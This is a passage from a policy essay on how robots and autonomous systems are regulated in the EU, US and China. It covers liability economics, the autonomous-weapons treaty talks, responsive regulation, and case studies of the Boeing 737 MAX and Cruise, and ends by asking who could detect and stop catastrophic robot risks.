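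The Machinery Regulation sets goals and mostly leaves the engineering details to standards. For example, it requires a robot to be stable but doesn't specify how hard a tester should push it. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for machinery. Most of the experts who write these standards work for industry, as do most of those at ISO, whose standards CEN and CENELEC often adopt.

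The Commission then assesses each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a "harmonised" standard. A robot that follows it has "presumed conformity", meaning authorities must assume the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker may use another method but must then prove that it meets those requirements, so following the standard is usually cheaper.

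The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Engineers employed by robot makers therefore help write the law their employers must follow. The Commission can write its own technical specifications, but only if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver one that does not meet the request. Even the independent bodies that check machines can belong to an industry association, as long as they prove they have no conflict of interest.

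This arrangement gives the state access to expertise it would struggle to hire, but it also means the law can start to apply before anyone has agreed on how to comply. ISO's standard for two-legged industrial robots is due by mid-2028, almost a year and a half after the regulation starts to apply. Until then, makers have to persuade authorities that their humanoids fall safely, with no agreed test that either side can use.

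### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI that performs a safety function in certain products. A robot with such a system would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the EU removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

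The change followed a long dispute. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt several kinds of regulated product, including toys and medical devices, because they already had their own safety laws. The disagreement nearly ended the negotiations a week before the deal. The final text made the change for only one of these products, machinery.

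EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise makers' duties, not remove them. A maker should no longer need separate assessments for its AI safety system and the whole machine. EUROGIP adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

Trade unions are more worried. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) commentary in Social Europe, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. It argues that the change leaves AI safeguards for machines uncertain for two years. Makers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

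The delay is a weaker objection than it appears, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other products to the same date in 2028. The content of the new rules matters more. They have to reflect the AI Act's requirements to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Such monitoring and reporting could help authorities notice a fault that many robots share, but weaker versions of these requirements would lose much of that benefit.

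Industry has also tried to delay parts of the Machinery Regulation. The *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CECIMO, the association of European machine-tool makers, asked the Commission to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity requirements to December 2027. That would match the Cyber Resilience Act's date and spare companies from preparing twice with too few security specialists. ETUC opposed this request and another to postpone independent checks of learned safety systems. The Omnibus included neither delay.

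### Security updates and compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, though not cars or products made only for defence. Makers will have to fix security flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. They already have to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

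This law addresses fleet hijacking more directly than any other described here. It would have given Unitree a strong reason to answer the researchers who reported a flaw in 2025, although the 24-hour rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using. The act also favours automatic security updates where they suit the product. These updates close known flaws quickly, but keep every robot dependent on the maker's update channel.

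The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation after an accident. European manufacturers have long had to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if nobody was careless. The new version treats software as a product and makes companies liable for defects that result from their updates or from their failure to supply security updates. If a case is so complex that the victim would struggle to prove it, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury.

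The directive also removes a limit that would have benefited the owner of a large fleet. The old version let countries cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, provided the cap was at least €70 million. If one bad update injured 7,000 people, a €70 million cap would leave an average of €10,000 each.

### Rules in the United States and China

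American law acts mostly after a robot has proved dangerous. The workplace safety regulator can fine an employer, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, but no federal agency has to approve a humanoid before it goes on sale. Self-driving cars and drones have more specific rules. Perlo and colleagues note that drones, for example, have to broadcast their identity and location, and they describe a proposed federal programme in which makers of self-driving cars would disclose how they train and oversee the cars. The programme could serve as a model for other robots, but it is unclear which agency would run it.

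The newest American restrictions (the July 2026 import ban on new foreign models and the Pentagon's listing of Unitree) depend on where a robot comes from. They make it harder for a foreign government to command a large fleet inside the United States, but they do not make an American company's update server safer or remove robots already in the country.

The main American rule on armed robots is a policy the Pentagon set for itself. Its 2023 directive says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon can also waive the reviews in an emergency or rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

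China governs humanoids mainly through industrial policy and standards. In late 2025 its industry ministry set up a committee to write humanoid standards, and the deputy heads include founders of Unitree and AgiBot. China therefore also relies on industry for technical detail. Chinese officials have more freedom to act without a specific rule, as they apparently did when they halted new licences for driverless cars after the Wuhan breakdown. That freedom would also let them take command of a company's robots. A 2017 law already requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work.

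China has also banned exports of civilian drones for military use since September 2023. Both armies in Ukraine have continued to rely on Chinese drones and parts, because dealers can hide the final buyer and many parts have civilian uses.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it does not cover naval drones that could track submarines.

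### What existing laws leave out

Perlo and colleagues looked for gaps like these in American, British and EU policy. Their survey covers only civilian robots, leaves out China and predates the Omnibus, but most of its criticisms still apply.

Perlo and colleagues are concerned first with a gap in certification. A regulator knows roughly what to test in a car because it mostly stays on roads, but a general-purpose robot might work in a school, a bedroom and a warehouse in the same week. They think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test locks and materials to judge such a machine, and nobody has decided who should. They want national bodies to require safety tests before robots go into public use.

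The EU could do part of this without a new law. The Commission can add a category of machines to the list of those that need independent checks if they pose a serious risk and existing ways of assessing that risk are uncertain. In deciding, it has to consider how many people the harm could affect. On those grounds, it could require independent checks for humanoids, or for robots that all get their updates from one server.

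A law that requires robot testing also depends on good tests, and Perlo and colleagues found few. Google DeepMind has since published more demanding tests of its own models, but no law requires a maker to reach a particular score.

They also found the rules on monitoring robots after sale unclear. The Machinery Regulation requires that it always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine, but this could mean that the owner presses a button, the maker sends an update or an official intervenes. The difference is crucial for a hijacked fleet, because the intruder may control the maker's update channel.

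Perlo and colleagues also call the EU's rules on how long to keep safety data contradictory, since the Machinery Regulation specifies a year and the AI Act at least six months. This is a smaller problem than they suggest, because a maker that kept the data for a year would satisfy both, and the AI Act's period no longer applies directly to machinery.

Laws also differ on who is responsible for a robot's actions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company legally responsible while a car drives itself. Germany holds the "keeper" of a highly automated car, roughly its owner, strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues worry that the German approach neglects the companies that built the car and updated its software. If one update caused 10,000 crashes, suing each car's keeper would be a slow way to hold the company that sent the update responsible.

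The largest gaps in the law concern political or economic harm. Perlo and colleagues found a serious lack of policy on the concentration of power for ordinary robots, self-driving cars and software agents. They also ask whether robots should be allowed to build other robots, which none of the laws described here addresses. A factory that used robots to expand itself and build its own robot workforce could comply with the Machinery Regulation as long as each robot did, however fast the factory grew.

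### Why the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, the state might not need detailed rules, because each company would buy every safeguard that was worth its cost. Liability works fairly well this way for ordinary accidents. In *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, White and Baum (2017) argue that existing law, perhaps with minor changes, can handle current and near-future robots. They think robots that could cause a global catastrophe pose a much greater challenge.

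After the worst catastrophes there might be no working court to hear a claim and nobody left to make one. Liability fails well before that point, though, because no company can pay out more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In a simple version of his model, a company chooses how much to spend on safety, *x*, to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

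company's cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *W*)

Here *H* is the harm from an accident, *W* is everything the company owns, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company's spending *x* rises. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*. The company's cost is the same as society's as long as the company can pay for all the harm. When *H* is larger than *W*, the company ignores any harm beyond *W* and spends too little.

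Suppose a robot maker worth $9 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. A separate stop channel would halve that chance and cost $20 million a year. It would save society an average of $500 million a year (0.00005 × $10 trillion), far more than it costs. But the company can lose no more than the $9 billion it is worth, so the channel would save it an average of only $450,000 a year (0.00005 × $9 billion). A company that cared only about money would not buy it.

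Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would treat the stop channel as reasonable care, buying it would save the company its entire expected liability of $900,000 a year (0.0001 × $9 billion). That doubles the incentive but leaves it far below $20 million.

Compulsory insurance would help if insurers inspected companies and charged careless ones more. But in this example, the policy would have to cover about $400 billion before the saving in premiums matched the cost of the stop channel. By comparison, the American nuclear industry's insurance and shared fund total about $16 billion.

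The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose extra damages for a small accident if it showed that the company had risked a much larger one. The company could still pay at that stage, so the threat of damages could deter it. For example, if a few injuries revealed that anyone could take over a maker's whole fleet of robots, the maker might owe far more than the cost of those injuries. But some disasters happen without a smaller accident first, and American courts usually strike down punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual harm.

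A safety rule avoids the problem of a company that cannot pay for the damage it causes, because a regulator can penalize the company before any disaster. If the maker could not sell its robots without a separate stop channel, spending $20 million on one would make sense. The regulator would still have to know that the channel was needed and be able to check that it worked.

Armed forces are even harder to hold liable in court. Governments have broad immunity from claims over what their soldiers do in war, and a 1988 US Supreme Court decision protects many suppliers that build military equipment to the government's specifications. Governments would therefore have to agree to restrain themselves on autonomous weapons.

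### The talks on autonomous weapons

Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. An armed force must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon it uses. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that countries disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules.

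States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before a major review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an agreement but not on whether it should be binding.

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, gave supporters of a treaty reason to hope for more by approving a resolution on the subject. According to Anews, the Red Cross described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up little by voting for one.

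Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries favoured adopting binding rules fairly soon, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the plan.

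Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other groups, called for a one-year deadline for a treaty and accused some states of using the consensus rule to prevent progress. The conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as saying that the final text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

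Under the compromise, the experts have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. But the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

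The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules. The United States has long maintained that existing law is sufficient and that more precise weapons could spare civilians, and Russia also considers existing law adequate. China has taken a position between the two sides. In a 2022 paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China.

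A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon without changing how it looks. Limits on things that inspectors can see, such as stocks of armed drones, would be easier to check. They would also do more to prevent a catastrophe, because small drones can kill on a mass scale only in large numbers. But a country at war is unlikely to accept such limits. Ukraine alone will make about 20 million drones before the experts finish their work, if it keeps up the rate President Zelensky claims.

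The forum is also poorly suited to the most plausible form of mass killing by drone, in which a government attacks its own people. The convention covers wars, including civil wars for states that have accepted an amendment, but not riots or other unrest short of armed conflict, so it might not cover a ruler's use of drones against unarmed crowds. Human rights law and the Genocide Convention would still forbid the killing, but a new treaty could also make the weapons harder to obtain.

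If the talks fail again, willing countries could write a treaty elsewhere. They did this with landmines in the 1990s, after the same convention had produced only partial limits. More than 160 countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it, citing the threat from Russia.

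## Choosing between industry-led, regulation-only and combined oversight

Few systems of oversight are purely industry-led or purely governmental. INPO, the US nuclear industry's own oversight body, could embarrass a badly run plant, but only the federal regulator could shut it down. European robot law relies on standards that robot makers' engineers help to write. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), an influential book on how governments oversee business, treats this mixture as inevitable. It argues that the debate between regulation and deregulation had become stale, and that it was more useful to ask how the two should fit together.

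Comparing the pure forms still shows what each contributes. An industry-led approach lets companies set the rules, while a regulation-only approach relies on binding state rules and penalties. Under co-regulation, the state sets duties and penalties, and industry bodies write or check the technical detail. The ratings below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Criterion | Industry-led | Regulation-only | Co-regulation |
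|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Mixed: companies can sign a pledge within months, but consensus standards can take years | Slow: the EU took 17 years to replace its machinery law | Medium: engineers can update a standard without a new law |
| Technical knowledge | High: engineers know their own machines | Low to medium: officials depend on what companies tell them | High, if officials can check what they hear |
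| Companies that refuse to join | Poor: they can ignore the rules | Good: the law binds every seller in the country | Good, for the same reason |
| Penalties | Weak: expulsion costs little unless insurers or customers care | Strong: officials can fine companies and stop sales | Strong: the state keeps those powers |
| Reach across borders | Medium: standards are international but voluntary | Medium: a state can block imports but cannot inspect foreign servers at will | Medium to good: countries can enforce a shared standard |
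| Independence | Poor: companies judge themselves and one another | Good, unless officials grow too close to the industry | Medium: experts paid by industry still shape the rules |
| Action before the first disaster | Possible, but competition discourages it | Possible, but legislators often wait for a disaster | Best, if companies must show evidence before they sell |

Coverage and early action matter more than speed, because a single company outside the system could cause a catastrophe, and nobody would get a second chance to write better rules. Co-regulation rates best on both, but only if officials have enough staff and expertise to disagree with the industry.

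### Persuasion first, then penalties

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "responsive regulation", in which regulators start with persuasion and punish a company only if persuasion fails. They drew the available measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and increasingly severe penalties above it. Suppose an inspector finds that a robot maker's update server is badly protected. The inspector first explains the problem and agrees on a date for fixing it. If the company misses the date, it gets a warning letter. If it still doesn't fix the server, it faces a fine, then criminal prosecution, a suspension of sales and finally the loss of its licence. If it fixes the server at any stage, the inspector returns to persuasion.

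One reason to begin gently is that prosecution takes time. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes every offence will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Braithwaite also interviewed managers at drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and found that some obeyed expensive rules even when they faced almost no legal risk. Inspectors who treated these people as criminals made them resentful. Friendly inspectors learned more because employees often took them aside to point out problems that head office had refused to fix.

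Persuasion alone would let dishonest companies profit at the expense of honest ones. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War. He concluded that 20 percent of companies would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment.

Penalties have to rise because a company may find it cheaper to pay a fixed penalty than to comply. If proper security costs $2 million a year and the fine for neglecting it is $1 million a year, the company saves money by breaking the rule. But if the fine doubles every year, four years of neglect cost $15 million in fines, compared with $8 million for security. A regulator also needs the smaller penalties, because if its only power is to close a company, it will rarely use that power, and companies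 will know this.

The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion from game theory. He modelled the relationship as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains in the short run by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. A good strategy is tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, then retaliating, then forgiving if it starts to cooperate again.

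This strategy works only if there is another round in which to retaliate, and a global catastrophe might not leave one. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) therefore warns that regulators may have to go straight to the top of the pyramid when a risk is potentially catastrophic. It also points out that regulators can respond only to violations they detect. In the British fishing industry, for example, inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, and nobody could tell how many violations they missed. Regulators would have the same problem with robot makers, whose update servers are even harder to observe than fishing boats.

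Strong penalties are also expensive to maintain. Braithwaite (2005) acknowledges in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that many poorer countries have less capacity to impose them. A government could reasonably try persuasion first for faults that injure one person at a time, but forbid a company from selling a large fleet of robots until the company has shown that nobody can easily hijack it.

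### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation is a long-running example of co-regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to this programme in the late 2010s, while the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had fitted larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so it added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people aboard died. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing another 157.

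The FAA asked an international panel of aviation experts to review its approval of the 737 MAX. The panel found that the certification documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). It also concluded that the FAA lacked the resources and expertise to vet the changes fully (Insurance Journal, 2019, *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max*). The panel found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority.

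In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees with FAA authority said they had experienced such pressure. Some employees with this authority also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with results he considered catastrophic. Investigators found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about this.

The panel wrote that, with adequate FAA oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. The longer record supports this view, since American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while the FAA delegated much of its work.

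*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher. It described the FAA's failure as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It also noted that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had followed the rules. If so, better compliance would not have been enough to prevent the crashes.

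After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft on 11 March, two days before the United States did. Foreign authorities had mostly relied on the FAA's original approval, but they could still ground the aircraft independently, which proved useful.

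Congress changed the law in 2020 to require fuller disclosure of safety-critical systems and to protect employees with FAA authority from interference. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA then limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build each month. A robot regulator could use the same power to stop a fleet from growing until its maker had fixed a dangerous flaw.

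### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

By the time Cruise employees met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day, more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging. The DMV later said the employees had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud.

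The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented them.

Each layer of oversight caught something different. Cruise's staff found the dragging within hours, but no industry body could make the company disclose it. Federal rules required crash reports, but Cruise left the dragging out of its early ones. The DMV then learned, through contact with another agency, information that Cruise had not volunteered. Cruise's cars all ran similar software, so they could have repeated the mistake during the 22 days between the crash and the suspension.

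The suspension was far more effective than the fines. Cruise eventually paid about $2.1 million to two regulators and federal prosecutors, a tiny amount compared with the more than $10 billion that its owner, General Motors, had spent on the company. But after losing its California permits, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and updated the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later.

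The DMV could skip the lower levels of the pyramid because Cruise needed its permit to operate, whereas makers of warehouse humanoids need no such permit.

### Making developers prove safety first

AI developers, whose models control some robots, faced proposals for both voluntary and mandatory oversight in September 2026. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported, which suggests that a large company may welcome binding rules if they also bind its competitors. Three weeks later OpenAI and five other technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to the Associated Press. Illinois, by contrast, has a law on auditing AI developers.

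A stricter proposal would make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it, instead of making regulators prove that it is dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of large-scale harm, and that developers show their activities keep the risk below it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper does not say whether these probabilities are per year or over some other period, which a real rule would have to specify.

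Developers could support their case that a system is safe with tests of its behaviour, evidence about its internal workings, and mathematical proofs about how they built it. Regulators could also examine the company's security, its plans for emergencies and how its managers treat safety concerns. American nuclear regulators already require reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years.

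Reactor designers can draw on decades of data about pumps and valves, but robot makers have no comparable record for learned models. Wasil and colleagues accept that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. If a regulator demanded a precise probability, companies might invent one. Evidence of limits on damage, such as how many robots someone could command with one stolen key, would be more credible.

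Thierer objects that making developers prove their products harmless would greatly limit innovation. Customers would lose useful products, prices would rise, and engineers would learn less from trial and error. This objection is strong for ordinary products, because developers can learn from their failures. Waymo, for example, learned from the San Francisco blackout how to handle the next one. The objection is much weaker when a failure could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it.

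Another objection is that only large companies could afford to prove their robots are safe. If a safety case costs $10 million, a company selling 100,000 robots pays $100 per robot, while one selling 500 pays $20,000, more than the price of some humanoids. The rule could drive small makers out of business and leave a few companies in control of most robots, making one of the catastrophic risks worse.

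A regulator could avoid much of this by demanding more evidence as a fleet grows. Perlo and colleagues recommend setting requirements by level of risk, so a robotic toy would not face the same tests as a self-driving limousine. A start-up with 500 warehouse robots might only have to show that they meet ordinary safety standards. A full case could become compulsory at 50,000 robots, or earlier if hospitals depended on them.

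### Who could detect and stop each danger

Intelligence agencies could probably detect a large build-up of autonomous weapons, because tens of millions of drones need factories, explosives and warehouses. Suppliers of motors and chips might notice unusual orders even sooner. But nobody can reliably detect a software update that lets piloted drones start choosing their own targets. Governments could block exports of parts, and legislators could refuse to fund the weapons. If a ruler used drones against his own people, however, stopping him might require a mutiny or foreign intervention. Company pledges and product-safety laws would do little to stop him, and the treaty talks may not produce binding rules.

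Combined oversight by industry and regulators suits fleets of civilian robots best. The maker will usually notice a fault first, but outside researchers may find a security flaw before an attacker uses it. The maker can halt updates, a regulator can suspend sales or permits, and people on site can switch off individual robots. Perlo and colleagues report that China announced rules for remote software updates to self-driving cars because an update can introduce bugs or conceal defects. Similar rules for other robots would help, but they would not stop a foreign government from forcing a maker to misuse its update system. They also would not show how much hospitals depend on robots overall.

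Robots that build robots would be fairly easy to detect while they still needed large factories, imported chips and a lot of electricity. Governments could refuse planning permission or restrict exports of chips and precision parts. But no authority clearly has the job of deciding when such a factory has become too independent of people. Factories could report each year what share of their parts and repairs still required human workers. If that share fell, governments would have time to act while they could still cut off supplies.

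A small group trying to command a robot army might control both the company and the regulator, so neither would be a reliable safeguard. Technicians and soldiers would be among the first to notice that a few people had gained control of the robots' digital keys, and they would need a way to report it to courts, legislators and journalists outside the group's control. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* proposes a third party alongside the state and business as the general remedy for regulatory capture. For military robots, this could be a legislative committee with its own engineers and the right to inspect who holds the keys. The committee could cut funding or order a change of command before a coup, but it would have little power once the robots were obeying the plotters.

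Staff at an automated laboratory, and the software that checks its experiments, could detect a dangerous request before the robots start work. If the customer needs synthetic genes, the DNA supplier could separately detect it. Either company can refuse the order, and a government can investigate the customer or withdraw research funding. A state weapons programme, or a private laboratory that runs its own robots and makes its own DNA, could avoid both checks. Inspectors would need the state's permission to enter a building used by its weapons programme.
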